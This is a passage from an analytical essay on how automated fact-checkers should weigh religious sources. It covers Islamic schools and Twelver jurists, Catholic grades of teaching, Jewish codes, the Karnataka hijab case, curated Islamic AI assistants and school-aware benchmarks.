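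A search engine can't distinguish these layers. It may return an accurate quotation of a view that al-Shafi'i later gave up, or one in which Abu Hanifa permits drinks that later Hanafi jurists forbid. The verifier therefore has to record whether the document presents a view as relied-upon, as a minority opinion or only as history.

Jurists also sometimes borrow from another school. Classical Hanafi law made the wife of a missing man wait until he could be presumed dead of old age, which could keep her from remarrying for most of her life. In the early 1930s the Indian Hanafi scholar Ashraf Ali Thanawi argued that Hanafi judges should apply the Maliki rule, under which she may seek release after four years, and many later Indian Hanafi fatwas allow this. A verifier without dates would treat accurate reports of the classical rule and the later fatwas as contradicting each other.

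### Following a living jurist

In Twelver Shi'ism, an adult who lacks the training to derive the law should ordinarily follow a jurist who has it, preferably the most learned one alive. Believers identify these senior jurists through their own knowledge, the testimony of experts or general reputation. No office appoints them, and two members of a family may follow different ones. Most jurists don't allow anyone to begin following a jurist who has died, although many let existing followers continue.

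Rulings on chess show why it matters which jurist a claim names. In 1988 Ruhollah Khomeini, the leader of Iran's revolution, permitted playing without bets if people no longer regarded chess as a gambling game. Ali al-Sistani forbids it even without bets. A fact-checking system therefore can't give "Twelver law permits chess" a single label, but it can label "al-Sistani forbids chess", and the best evidence for that is on the jurist's own website. The major jurists agree on combining prayers, so the office of any one of them is a sufficient source on that question.

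For a Twelver ruling, the record should include the jurist's name, the date, whether the jurist is still alive, and whether the answer is a definite ruling or a precaution, none of which is included in a domain rating for sistani.org.

### Grades of Catholic teaching

Catholic teaching has a central authority, but its documents carry different weights. Section 25 of *Lumen Gentium* (1964), the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church, sets out the main distinctions. A solemn definition by a pope or a council of bishops is infallible, and so is a teaching that bishops across the world agree in presenting as final. A pope's other official teaching binds Catholics less strictly. A single bishop is not infallible, but Catholics in the diocese owe respect to the bishop's official teaching.

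*Commentary on the Profession of Faith* (Bertone and Ratzinger, 1998) explains the grades of Church teaching. The Vatican's doctrinal office issued it while Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, was its head. The commentary accompanies a formula that people recite when they take up certain positions in the Church.

| Grade | What Catholics owe it | Examples | Consequence of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
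| Divinely revealed | The assent of faith | The articles of the Creed; original sin | Heresy, if the person persists |
| To be held definitively | Firm and definitive assent | The wrongness of euthanasia; ordination only of men; the invalidity of Anglican ordinations | Loss of full communion with the Church |
| Official but not definitive | "Religious submission of will and intellect" | None by name | An opinion that officials may call erroneous, rash or dangerous |

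The Catholic Church can teach a doctrine definitively without solemnly defining it. According to Bertone and Ratzinger, Pope John Paul II chose not to define the doctrine that only men can be priests, but confirmed that the world's bishops had already taught it infallibly. A verifier that searched for a solemn definition could wrongly reject the claim that the Church teaches this definitively. A doctrine's grade can also rise. Catholics treated papal infallibility as definitive before 1870, when the First Vatican Council defined it as divinely revealed.

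Bertone and Ratzinger list three signs of how much weight a teaching in the lowest grade carries: the nature of the document, how often popes or bishops repeat the doctrine, and the wording. A verifier can check all three, though it would have to read more than one document to measure repetition.

Contraception is not among their examples, and Catholic theologians disagree about the grade of the teaching against it. John Ford and Germain Grisez argued in 1978 that bishops had taught it infallibly for centuries. The Jesuit Francis Sullivan replied that no one had shown that bishops agreed in presenting it as final. *Humanae Vitae* is enough to establish that the Church teaches that contraception is wrong, but not that it teaches this infallibly. A verifier should therefore label "the Church teaches infallibly that contraception is wrong" as unsupported unless other evidence settles the dispute.

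An author's office does not determine how authoritative a statement is. Benedict XVI published a book about Jesus in 2007, while he was pope, and wrote in the foreword that it was not official teaching and that readers were free to contradict him. A bishop's remark in an interview has even less claim to be the Church's teaching.

All these kinds of text can appear on one site. The Vatican's list of doctrinal documents includes the 1998 formula, its commentary and a set of "considerations" on the pope's primacy. The Vatican's website also has a speech in which John Paul II (1997) told the doctrinal office that the Church's authority includes "various degrees of teaching". A domain rating gives the speech, the considerations and an encyclical the same score.

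L'Osservatore Romano, the Vatican's newspaper, prints texts that differ in authority. It printed the commentary on 15 July 1998. A week later it printed *Problem of Dissent in Light of the Commentary on the Concluding Formula* (Garuti, 1998), a Franciscan theologian's signed article about Catholics who reject official teaching. The article helps explain the commentary, but its author could not bind anyone. Suppose a reranker multiplies each document's relevance by the newspaper's rating of 0.8. For a question about dissent, the article might have a relevance of 0.9 and the commentary 0.7, so the article would rank first, with 0.72 against 0.56. If the reranker instead used weights of 0.4 for a signed article and 1.0 for an official text, the commentary would rank first, with 0.70 against 0.36.

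Conversely, an official text may appear on an unofficial site. Catholic Culture, an independent American website, hosts both the commentary and the article. If the copy is accurate, the site's reputation doesn't affect the commentary's authority. The verifier should record who issued a document, in what form and when, and use the host only as a clue to whether the text is genuine.

### Codes, responsa and rabbis in Jewish law

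The Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic debate, preserves opinions that its editors rejected. In most disputes between the schools of Hillel and Shammai, for example, the law follows Hillel, but the text gives both sides. An accurate quotation from the Talmud can therefore contradict the law.

Later rabbis wrote codes to make the law easier to find. The most influential is the *Shulchan Aruch*, which Joseph Karo, a Sephardi rabbi, completed in 1563. Moses Isserles of Kraków soon added notes where the practice of Ashkenazi Jews, in central and eastern Europe, differed. Karo permits eating rice during Passover, while Isserles records the Ashkenazi custom of abstaining. Printed editions put both texts on the same page. The claim "Jewish law forbids rice on Passover" is therefore too vague to check, but the same claim about traditional Ashkenazi practice is supported. A verifier that indexes Karo's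 text and Isserles's notes as one source may confirm either answer for either community.

Rabbis deal with new questions in responsa, written answers to particular cases. A responsum may permit something because the questioner is ill or would lose a livelihood, so a record of the ruling should include the facts of the case. A responsum's authority depends on who accepts its author. Observant Jews generally take their questions to the rabbi of their own community, or to a decisor (*posek*) whom that community follows, so a famous decisor's ruling may bind one congregation but not a neighboring one. The Talmud discourages anyone who has received a strict answer from asking a second rabbi for a lenient one.

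A single official body can approve opposing opinions. In December 2006 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a movement between Orthodoxy and Reform, voted on whether gay men and lesbians could become rabbis. The committee has 25 voting members and counts any opinion with at least six votes as valid. A paper in favour and a paper against each received 13 votes, with one member voting for both. Each seminary and congregation could then choose which to follow. "The committee approved an opinion permitting ordination" and "the committee approved an opinion forbidding it" are both true, but a verifier that searches for opposing passages would find one for each claim and could label both contradicted.

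### Traditions without a central body

Baptists give the final say on doctrine and ministry to the local congregation. National conventions publish statements of faith but can't impose them on a church. The statement of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Baptist body in the United States, limits the office of pastor to men. American Baptist Churches USA, a separate body, has ordained women for more than a century. The Southern Baptists expelled Saddleback Church in California in 2023 for appointing women as pastors, but the women kept their posts because only Saddleback could remove them. A convention's website is good evidence of the convention's position, but a church's own page is better evidence of what that church teaches, however small its audience. No one can check the claim "Baptists reject women pastors" without knowing which Baptist body it refers to.

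Hinduism has no founder, no single creed and no office with authority over all Hindus. Many Hindus revere the Vedas, but a worshipper's obligations may come from a guru's lineage, a family custom or the rules of one temple. The temple at Sabarimala in Kerala, for example, traditionally excluded women between the ages of 10 and 50. A verifier would find better evidence of this rule in the temple's records, its priests' statements or a court's findings than in ancient scripture, where the rule does not appear.

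Some religions have little written doctrine. K. Parameshwar, a lawyer whom India's Supreme Court appointed to assist it in a religious freedom case, raised this problem in May 2026. He gave the example of tribal religion, which may not trace to any doctrinal belief, and argued that a legal test based on doctrine would leave it unprotected (Saxena, 2026, *'Essential Religious Practice Doctrine Is Elitist'*). A verifier that accepts only official texts has the same defect. For such a community, an anthropologist's account or a recorded interview with elders may be the best evidence available, and the record should specify the village or group it describes.

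### Who counts as a member

A ranking of a tradition's authorities assumes agreement about who belongs to the tradition. Ahmadis, who follow the movement Mirza Ghulam Ahmad founded in India in 1889, call themselves Muslims. Most other Muslims disagree, chiefly because they believe prophethood ended with Muhammad, while the larger Ahmadi branch regards Ahmad as a prophet. Pakistan amended its constitution in 1974 to declare Ahmadis non-Muslims, and it has been a crime there since 1984 for them to call themselves Muslims. In India, the Kerala High Court held in 1970 that they are Muslims.

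Neither state has religious authority over Muslims elsewhere, and Sunni Islam has no central office that could settle the matter. A verifier should report the dispute instead of adopting one side's definition. It can still check most related claims, such as those about what each group teaches on the death of Jesus. Ahmadis teach that he survived the crucifixion and later died a natural death in Kashmir, while Muslims have traditionally believed that God raised him alive to heaven.

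| Claim | Does the label depend on whether Ahmadis are Muslims? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadis teach that Jesus died in Kashmir | No | Supported |
| Most Muslims believe that Jesus died in Kashmir | No | Contradicted |
| No Muslims believe that Jesus died in Kashmir | Yes | Disputed membership; no single label |

The second row doesn't depend on whether Ahmadis count as Muslims, because there are too few of them to affect it. Independent estimates usually put Ahmadis at 10 to 20 million, and the world has about two billion Muslims, so including them changes the total by 1% at most. Membership matters mainly for claims about "all" or "no" members and for claims that leave out the quantity. "Muslims believe that Jesus died in Kashmir" is misleading even to someone who accepts Ahmadis as Muslims.

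A verifier may fail to identify which tradition published a page. The Ahmadiyya community's official site is alislam.org, while al-islam.org, with a hyphen, is a Twelver library. Neither address identifies its tradition, and RAVE, which scores pages by type of address, would give both 0.65. An approved-source list that excluded Ahmadi sites would prevent some confusion, but it would also remove the best evidence for the first row. Recording each document's tradition prevents the confusion and keeps that evidence.

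### The Karnataka hijab judgment

Courts sometimes have to choose among religious authorities too, and they publish their reasoning. In February 2022 a government college in the Indian state of Karnataka refused entry to students who wore the hijab, and the state issued an order requiring uniforms. Students challenged the order. Indian courts have generally protected a religious practice only if it is essential to the religion, so the Karnataka High Court asked whether Islam requires the hijab.

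Supreme Court Observer's *Petition for Aisat Shifa* (2022) reproduces the judgment of 15 March. Lawyers had cited eight translators and commentators on the Qur'an, and the three judges relied on one, Abdullah Yusuf Ali, whose translation and commentary date from the 1930s. They did so, citing the lawyers' broad agreement that the work was reliable, the Supreme Court's use of it in a 2017 case on Muslim divorce, and their own view that it appealed to "reason & justice".

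The two central passages were Qur'an 24:31, which tells believing women to draw their veils over their bosoms, and 33:59, which tells them to put on outer garments when they go out. In notes to the second passage, Yusuf Ali explained that the times were insecure and that the rule was "not absolute". The judges also pointed to the lack of any penalty for not wearing the hijab, and concluded that the Qur'an only recommends it. They added that the practice had more to do with culture than religion.

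The students also cited two reports from al-Bukhari's collection, in which women respond to the first passage by covering their heads and faces. The judges discounted these reports partly because the translator, Muhammad Muhsin Khan, had directed a university hospital, and "credentials required for a commentator cannot be assumed" from that position. They also held that a hadith cannot turn a recommendation in the Qur'an into a command. According to Bar and Bench's *Hijab ban verdict*, the judges complained that no Muslim cleric had given sworn evidence about the verses.

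The judges' treatment of al-Bukhari was the weakest part of their reasoning by the standards of Sunni scholarship. A hadith's grade depends on its transmitters, not on its later English translator. The judges had reason to be cautious, because Khan inserted explanations such as "faces" into the translated verse, but they should have compared the translation with the Arabic. Sunni jurists also routinely base obligations, including many details of the daily prayers, on sound hadith.

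The judges had themselves quoted a standard Indian textbook's rule that courts should not set their own reading of the Qur'an against the express rulings of ancient and eminent commentators. All four Sunni schools, and Twelver jurists, have traditionally required women to cover their hair in front of unrelated men. Yusuf Ali, a respected modern writer, explained in his preface that where older commentators disagreed, he chose the opinion he found most reasonable. His notes are therefore evidence of one interpretation and don't establish what the schools require.

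The judges' choice is easier to defend as a matter of court procedure. The students' own lawyers relied on Yusuf Ali, and judges in an adversarial system can reasonably use a text that both sides accept. This defence does not apply to a verifier, which can search for other authorities without waiting for someone to submit them.

Supreme Court Observer's *The Texts That Made The Hijab Judgment* also criticises the range of sources. The judges referred to twenty academic texts, none by a Muslim woman. They relied for the history of veiling on a paper by Sara Slininger, apparently a student at the time, who concluded that the women in question wanted freedom from stereotypes, not from headscarves. In Supreme Court Observer's *Petition for Samastha Kerala Jamiathul Ulema* (2022), a body of Muslim scholars argues that the Qur'an requires women to cover the head and neck. The scholars consider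 the covering essential, whatever garment is used, so it matters little to their argument whether the Qur'an uses the word "hijab" for a headscarf.

The judgment is conclusive evidence that the High Court held the hijab not to be essential to Islam, but weak evidence for the claim "Sunni law does not require women to cover their hair", which the Sunni schools' legal manuals contradict. A domain rating could easily give the judgment more weight than Islamic legal sources on the second claim, because a court's website will usually score higher than a fatwa service.

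### The appeals and the position in 2026

The Supreme Court of India (2022) split on the appeals in October. Justice Hemant Gupta upheld the ban on different grounds, asking whether the state may regulate even an essential practice in a secular school. Justice Sudhanshu Dhulia would have struck it down and thought the High Court should never have taken up the religious question. "Courts are not the forums to solve theological questions," he wrote, because a religion will always contain more than one view and nothing authorises a court to pick one. He considered it enough that the students' belief was sincere and harmed no one. Ahmed, Bhat and colleagues (2022) had also argued in *Prohibiting Hijab in Educational Institutions* that the constitutional issues went beyond whether the practice was essential.

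The split left the High Court's judgment in place until a larger bench could hear the appeals. According to Hindustan Times' *Karnataka revokes 2022 hijab order, permits religious symbols with uniform*, the state withdrew the ban on 13 May 2026 and now lets students wear the hijab, turban and some other religious symbols with their uniforms.

The next day, nine Supreme Court judges finished hearing a separate case that arose from the exclusion of women at Sabarimala and could change the essential-practice test. According to Hindustan Times' *Nine-judge SC bench reserves verdict in Sabarimala reference*, Justice M. M. Sundresh called the test "elitist in a way", and Justice B. V. Nagarathna suggested keeping it only as an aid for telling religious practices from secular ones. Nagarathna had begun writing by 1 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Justice Nagarathna first judge to start writing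 Sabarimala reference verdict* (2026), but the verdict was still pending on 15 November, when Rajput's *क्या परंपरा के नाम पर महिलाओं के अधिकार रुकेंगे* (2026) surveyed the disputes that depend on it.

On 21 August 2026 the Allahabad High Court upheld a school's hijab ban outside Karnataka. Choudhury reports in *Allahabad High Court verdict denying right to wear hijab in school* that the judges treated the Karnataka ruling as persuasive and found that the student had produced no authoritative religious text. On 20 November the Supreme Court ordered that the Allahabad judgment should not serve as a precedent and joined the case to the Karnataka appeals, which are still pending. A verifier that counted the two High Court judgments as independent findings about Islam would count some of the same reasoning twice.

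### The American rule

Courts in the United States avoid choosing among a religion's authorities. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, had quit his job at an Indiana foundry after being transferred to a department that made tank turrets. The state refused him unemployment benefits, and its highest court took into account that another Witness at the foundry saw nothing wrong with the work. The US Supreme Court ruled for Thomas by eight votes to one. It held that judges should ask only whether a person's conviction is honest and religious, and should not decide which of two believers has understood their shared faith correctly.

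The rule works because the court was deciding what Thomas was entitled to, and his own belief was enough to settle that. A verifier can apply the same rule to the claim "Thomas believed that his religion forbade him to make weapons". To check "Jehovah's Witnesses teach that members must not make weapons", it needs the publications of the Governing Body, the small group of men who set the Witnesses' doctrine, because the two workers' sincerity is not evidence of what the organisation teaches.

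## Approved-source lists for religious questions

A verifier can read what the Governing Body of Jehovah's Witnesses publishes only if its search tool is allowed to open jw.org, the Witnesses' official website. A developer who uses an approved-source list decides in advance whether to allow the site, often for thousands of claims at once.

### Domain settings in search tools

The companies behind the main language models also supply web search tools that developers can restrict by domain. With Anthropic's tool, a developer can include either a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones in a request. OpenAI's documentation in 2025 described a list of up to 100 allowed domains. An entry normally covers subdomains, so "vatican.va" also allows press.vatican.va. Anthropic's tool also accepts paths, so a developer can approve one section of a site.

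A list of allowed domains excludes any site that hasn't been added, including one that a jurist's office opened last week. A blocklist would admit that site, but it would also admit forged sites that are too new to have been blocked.

Both settings act only on web addresses. They have no field for a page's author, date or school of law. A developer who wants different lists for different claims has to write the code that chooses between them. Specifying a path within a site doesn't help with a seminary that posts its lectures on YouTube, because a video's address doesn't name the channel.

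### What a general list leaves out

Suppose a developer's rule approves established news outlets and any web address reserved for governments or universities, without mentioning religion. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, July 2026) provides a convenient test of this rule. It lists 18 platforms that chatbots commonly drew on in answers about Islam, including Quran.com, the hadith library Sunnah.com, several fatwa services and Egypt's state fatwa office.

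If the system recognises governments and universities by domain endings such as .gov, .edu and .ac.uk, only one of the 18 sources, Cambridge Muslim College, qualifies. Someone who checked each institution could add three more, bringing the total to four (22%). Al-Azhar is a university with an address ending in .eg, the Egyptian fatwa office is a state body with a .org address, and Qatar's ministry for religious endowments runs IslamWeb. The Qur'an and hadith libraries would still be excluded, so the verifier could not use them even to check the wording of a quotation.

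None of the four is a Twelver institution. The rule favours authorities backed by a state or a university, whatever their standing among believers. Turkey's Directorate of Religious Affairs has a .gov.tr address and would pass a rule that accepts national versions of .gov. The Vatican's site, vatican.va, and the site of Ali al-Sistani's office, sistani.org, would fail it.

### Lists built for Islam

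Developers of religious assistants usually approve only religious texts as sources. In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that has handled more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023. Its language model can query four collections: the Qur'an, the hadith with their grades, a roughly 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law, and an encyclopedia of commentary on the Qur'an. The assistant does not search the open web, and its developers write that "the corpus is the boundary of assertion".

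Ansari's standing instructions place it in the Sunni tradition. Under these instructions, it must not attribute a ruling to a scholar without a reference it can retrieve, or present minority opinions as mainstream. The second rule is sensible within Sunni law. But the Twelver ruling on combined prayers is a minority view among Muslims and mainstream among Twelvers, so the rule gives different results depending on which population the model applies it to.

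Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues built a comparable service at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, described in *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026). Users accessed it about 1.9 million times in less than a year. The service sorts questions into nine types and sends each to a suitable tool. According to *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes the wider platform, the tools search more than two million documents and over 51,000 hadith.

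Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator handles disagreement well, but only among Sunni schools. In disputed cases it shows the Hanafi division of an estate beside the majority's instead of choosing one. Suppose a man leaves $100,000, one daughter and one full brother. In Sunni law the daughter takes half as her fixed share, and the brother takes the other half as the nearest male relative on the father's side. In Twelver law the daughter excludes the brother and takes everything. The calculator would therefore give a Twelver family an answer that is wrong by $50,000. The prayer timetable has a similar gap. None of its four calculation methods is the one Twelver communities commonly use, in which the evening prayer begins some minutes after sunset.

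A Persian system has the reverse bias. For *FARSIQA*, Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) collected 735,000 documents from 23 sites that they call authoritative, and they write that they ensured diversity across Islamic perspectives. They print the full list, and the names suggest that most of the sites are Shi'i, including WikiShia, ImamatPedia, a seminary portal and the websites of three Twelver jurists. The site most likely to be Sunni, islamqa.com, supplies 1,000 documents, or about 0.1%. None of the twelve question-and-answer sites would pass the rule about news, governments and universities.

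The list is incomplete even for Twelver law. It omits sistani.org, and two of the three jurists whose websites it includes, al-Khoei and Bahjat, died in 1992 and 2009. A believer who now has to choose a living jurist could therefore need a ruling that the list doesn't include. When FARSIQA classes a question as obvious, it also skips its approved sources and answers from the language model's memory. One of the easy questions in the researchers' test set is how many units a traveller's prayer has. Schools differ on whether a traveller must shorten the prayer or merely may, so the answer even to a seemingly obvious question can depend on the school.

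### A Catholic and a Jewish library

Choosing sources is easier for a tradition with a central authority. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers from a library of official Catholic documents and theological works and cites them. Popes, councils and Vatican offices issue texts that anyone can identify, so the company did not have to invent a criterion for the core of its library. The library is suitable for checking the claim "the Church teaches that contraception is wrong", but it is unsuitable for checking claims about what most Catholics believe and a poor source on what Lutherans teach.

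Virtual Havruta, a study companion for Jewish texts, draws on Sefaria, a free online library that ranges from the Hebrew Bible and the Talmud to the later codes. Such a library preserves the disagreements recorded in its texts. For example, it holds both Karo's permission to eat rice at Passover and Isserles's note of the Ashkenazi custom against it. But a system like this will include recent opposing opinions, such as those the Conservative law committee approved in 2006, only if someone adds them.

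| System | Who chose the sources | Criterion | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | The project's developers | Recognised Sunni texts | Shi'i law |
| Fanar-Sadiq | Researchers in Qatar | Curated Islamic texts; Sunni rules for inheritance | Twelver inheritance and prayer times |
| FARSIQA | Two researchers in Iran | "Authoritative" Persian sites | Most Sunni sources; al-Sistani's own site |
| Magisterium AI | A private company | Official documents and theology | Lay opinion; other churches |
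| Virtual Havruta | Sefaria and its partners | Texts in Sefaria's library | Decisions that nobody has added |

### Benchmarks that name the school

A benchmark works like an approved-source list because whoever writes the reference answers decides which authorities can make an answer right. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, took this into account when they built FiqhQA from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a reference work on the four Sunni schools. They wrote 120 questions and gave each a separate answer for every school, in Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. One question asks about the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Hanafi and Maliki answers are that the law does not prescribe it, and the Shafi'i and Hanbali answers are that it does, so a model can answer correctly for the Hanafi school and incorrectly for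 the Shafi'i school.

GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct, but its score ranged from 56% on Hanafi law to 37% on Maliki law. The researchers suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. GPT-4o's score fell to 28% in Arabic, even though the encyclopedia is in Arabic.

Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would decline to answer. On a tenth of the questions, they told each model to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, and in a stricter version they added warnings about prison and fines. Under the stricter prompt, the Arabic-focused model Fanar declined 84% of the Arabic questions but only 4% of the English ones, where 54% of its answers were wrong. Each percentage is based on 48 answers, and the models are several generations old. Still, the result points to a risk in using a language model with an incomplete list of approved sources.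 The model should label a claim "unsupported" when the list has no relevant source, but how often it does so may depend on the language of the claim.

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,013 multiple-choice questions on the Qur'an, hadith and law. The 4,000 law questions are based on a single book, Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's survey of the four Sunni schools. A professor at al-Azhar reviewed 213 of them and approved 207. The law questions include 820 that ask for a named school's ruling, often with other schools' rulings as the wrong options, so these questions in effect test attributed claims.

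Another 800 questions name no school, and each of the four options is correct for a different school, so a model's choices show which school it defaults to when none is named. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school on the same measure, so a curated collection doesn't by itself remove a default preference.

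The statistics need more caution than the design. To find out whether a model's choices could be chance, Abdelaal and colleagues compared the observed number for each school with the expected number:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The researchers report that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a value of 16.06, showed a significant preference after a correction for testing 26 models. This is hard to reconcile with the figure for GPT-5.1. If 35.6% of its answers to 800 questions were Hanbali, that would be about 285, compared with 200 under an even split. Even if the model divided the rest equally among the other schools, χ² would be about 48. Perhaps the test covered far fewer answers. The researchers also suggest that some Arabic models prefer Hanafi rulings because Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf, but Saudi Arabia and Qatar mainly follow the Hanbali school.

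Both of these benchmarks leave out Shi'i law, but *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) includes it. It uses 38 legal works, selected from 60 for their standing within a school and their range of subjects, periods and genres. Ten of the works are Hanafi, eight Maliki, six Hanbali, five Shafi'i and four Twelver. Three belong to the Zaydi school, a branch of Shi'ism found mainly in Yemen, and two to the Zahiri school, a literalist school with few followers today. The researchers explain that fewer Shi'i and Zahiri works exist in machine-readable form. They list no work from the Ismaili branch of Shi'ism, and none from Ibadi Islam, which is neither Sunni nor Shi'i and has its centre in Oman.

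Most of the 718 test items are tied to a named book, which makes it clear whose law the question is about. Some contain a planted error, such as a Hanafi classic introduced as a major Maliki work. These items are a useful test for a verifier, which has to notice when a text credits a ruling to the wrong school. Six of the nine models accepted false premises more than 40% of the time. The benchmark tests comparison between schools much less than its coverage suggests. Only five items call for a synthesis across schools, and the published example contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, both Hanafi authorities.

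### Benchmarks with one right answer

In *SAHM*, Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) test models on Islamic finance and accounting in Arabic. For one of their seven tasks, they collected fatwas from 13 official websites in seven Arab countries and turned 2,000 of them into test questions. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 10, partly on whether it agrees with the ruling in the question's single reference fatwa. GPT-5 averaged 8.05.

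The researchers cleaned the fatwas by removing greetings, links and the names of scholars, which took away the clearest clue to whose ruling each one is. This matters when the schools of law disagree. Hanafi jurists, for example, require a woman to pay the alms tax on gold jewellery she wears, while the other three Sunni schools generally exempt her. If the reference answer came from a Maliki office, an accurate Hanafi answer would lose marks, and a reader of the cleaned text could not easily see why. In the multiple-choice version, the three wrong options are meant to reflect common misconceptions, and another school's ruling could end up among them. Elbadry and colleagues do not report how often either problem occurs.

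*IslamicFaithQA*, a test set of 3,810 questions, has the same weakness. The instructions in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) tell a language model to write one "gold answer" to each question, state "the Islamic ruling" and give a supporting source, such as a verse or a hadith. But the same source can support more than one ruling. Sunni and Twelver jurists, for example, derive different rules from the same verse on washing before prayer.

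| Benchmark | Sources for its questions on law | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA | One encyclopedia of four Sunni schools | A separate answer for each school |
| IslamicMMLU | One book on four Sunni schools | 820 questions name a school; 800 accept all four |
| IslamicLegalBench | 38 works from seven schools | Most questions name a particular book |
| SAHM | 13 official fatwa websites and a set of finance standards | One reference answer |

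### One claim against three lists

The claim about combined prayers shows how much the verdict can depend on the list. The table below illustrates this with what such sources usually contain, not with results from a verifier. The general list has news outlets, government sites and universities. The Sunni list has fatwa services and an encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools. The mixed list adds the offices of Twelver jurists and records the school of every source.

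| Claim | General list | Sunni list | Mixed list with school labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelver law lets the noon and afternoon prayers be combined without travel or need | Unsupported | Contradicted | Supported |
| Hanafi law allows combining prayers only during the pilgrimage | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| Muslims may not combine prayers without an excuse | Supported | Supported | The schools disagree; no single label |

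The Sunni list produces the worst error, even though its sources are accurate. The "contradicted" label depends on the judging model failing to account for whose law the fatwas state. A model that accounted for this would return "unsupported". The same list works well for the Hanafi claim, so a developer who tested it only on Sunni questions would find nothing wrong.

The school labels on the mixed list identify each source's school of law, which the pages often omit. A jurist's website typically states that an act is permissible without adding "in Twelver law", because its readers already know. Without the labels, the judging model could easily side with the majority of the pages.

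The third row is a bare claim. The narrower lists produce a confident answer to a question that the sources can't settle, because those lists leave out the sources that would disagree.

### The case for strict lists

Worshippers act on what they read, so errors have consequences. As late as mid-2025, according to Kadous and colleagues, ChatGPT was telling users that washing the knees was a preferred step in the ablution before prayer, which no school of Islamic law teaches. An invented hadith is worse, because it falsely attributes words to the Prophet. If a system may quote only from a fixed collection, a program can check every quotation against it.

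Abbas and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that curated sources help, because they tested their language model both alone and within the full system. The model alone answered 48.2% of the *IslamicFaithQA* questions correctly, and the full system answered 65.4%. On a set of fatwa questions, the score rose from 44.5% to 65.1%. Part of the gain may come from the system's calculators and its sorting of questions rather than the curated sources. Each question in both tests has a single reference answer, so the results can't show whether the system represents other schools fairly.

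Ansari's results suggest that a fixed collection helps most with hadith questions and false premises. On IslamicMMLU, Ansari scored 2.8 points above Gemini 3 Flash on hadith but 1.9 points below it on law. On IslamicLegalBench, it challenged 96.1% of false premises, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5, but their hallucination rates were almost the same (21.4% and 21.3%). The underlying models differ, so the collection may not explain either result. In a separate trial during Ramadan, human raters found no fabrication in 34 answers, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 8%.

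Strict lists also keep out people who have no training. Anyone can post a page in the form of a fatwa, and a search engine cannot check the author's qualifications. Several religious bodies are wary of AI for related reasons. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas. They also describe a Saudi "Fatwa Robot" that uses only pre-verified rulings and connects users to a live scholar when those rulings don't cover a question.

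Atif and colleagues point out that when an AI system gives a wrong religious answer, it is difficult to say who is responsible. A published list at least gives critics something to examine. Readers can see that al-Sistani's site is missing from FARSIQA's approved sources because its developers published the list, and they can read Ansari's instructions because the project publishes them. A search of the open web leaves no comparable record of who decided which sources counted.

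A fixed list should make the evidence more stable too. Akbar and colleagues had people in Australia and the United Kingdom ask chatbots 50 questions about Islam, and based their conclusions on the 25 with the fullest responses. Answers from the two countries were broadly similar in meaning, but they cited different sources and their references varied in completeness. In one example, the same question about faith was asked on two phones. One answer cited Islamic educational sites and hadith collections, while the other cited a mixture of sources that included social media and discussion forums.

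The study can't show that location caused the differences, because participants chose their own chatbots and subscriptions, and one set of British answers appears to have been incomplete. For a verifier, the cause matters less than the variation, because if the evidence changes between runs, the label may change too, even though the claim and the teaching are the same. An approved-source list narrows the possible sources, but the search tool may still rank them differently each time.

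### Who belongs on the list

These are strong reasons for an assistant that serves one community. Ansari's users can find out that it is Sunni, and a Sunni who asks about Sunni law is well served by Sunni books. A general verifier is different because it may receive claims about anyone.

To protect accuracy within a tradition, the compiler of an approved-source list has to decide who belongs to it. Anyone who compiles a list of "authentic Islamic sources" takes a side on whether Ahmadis are Muslims, even unintentionally. If the compiler leaves out alislam.org, the official Ahmadi website, the verifier will draw its information about Ahmadis only from people who deny that they are Muslims.

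The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a school. A list of official fatwa offices, like the one behind SAHM, gives governments a say in which jurists represent the law and leaves out independent jurists. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that datasets built from a single fatwa service could create a "legal monoculture" that erases Islamic law's diversity. Using several services with the same outlook would have almost the same effect, and the list would look more diverse than it was.

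Much of the damage occurs when someone reuses a list without its description. Abdelaal and colleagues state that their benchmark, *IslamicMMLU*, covers Sunni Islam and excludes Shi'i Muslims, whom they put at about 15% of all Muslims. The title does not mention this limit. A developer who chose sources by their scores on the benchmark could build a verifier that reflects only Sunni Islam without realizing it.

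Elmahjub and colleagues cite Malaysian scholars who recommend that an AI system either specify its legal tradition or present answers from several. A verifier could easily do the first by adding the scope of its source list to the label. For the claim about Twelver prayers, "No support found in Sunni sources" would be accurate, and readers could see that they should check Shia sources next.

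## Making a source's credibility depend on the claim

Stating the scope of a source list in the label tells readers what the verifier searched, but the verifier still treats each source as equally reliable on every claim. A more thorough fix is claim-dependent credibility, which replaces each source's single score with a separate score for each kind of claim. Ali al-Sistani's office would score very high on what al-Sistani permits, much lower on how many Twelvers obey his rulings, and no better than any other non-medical source on whether a drug works.

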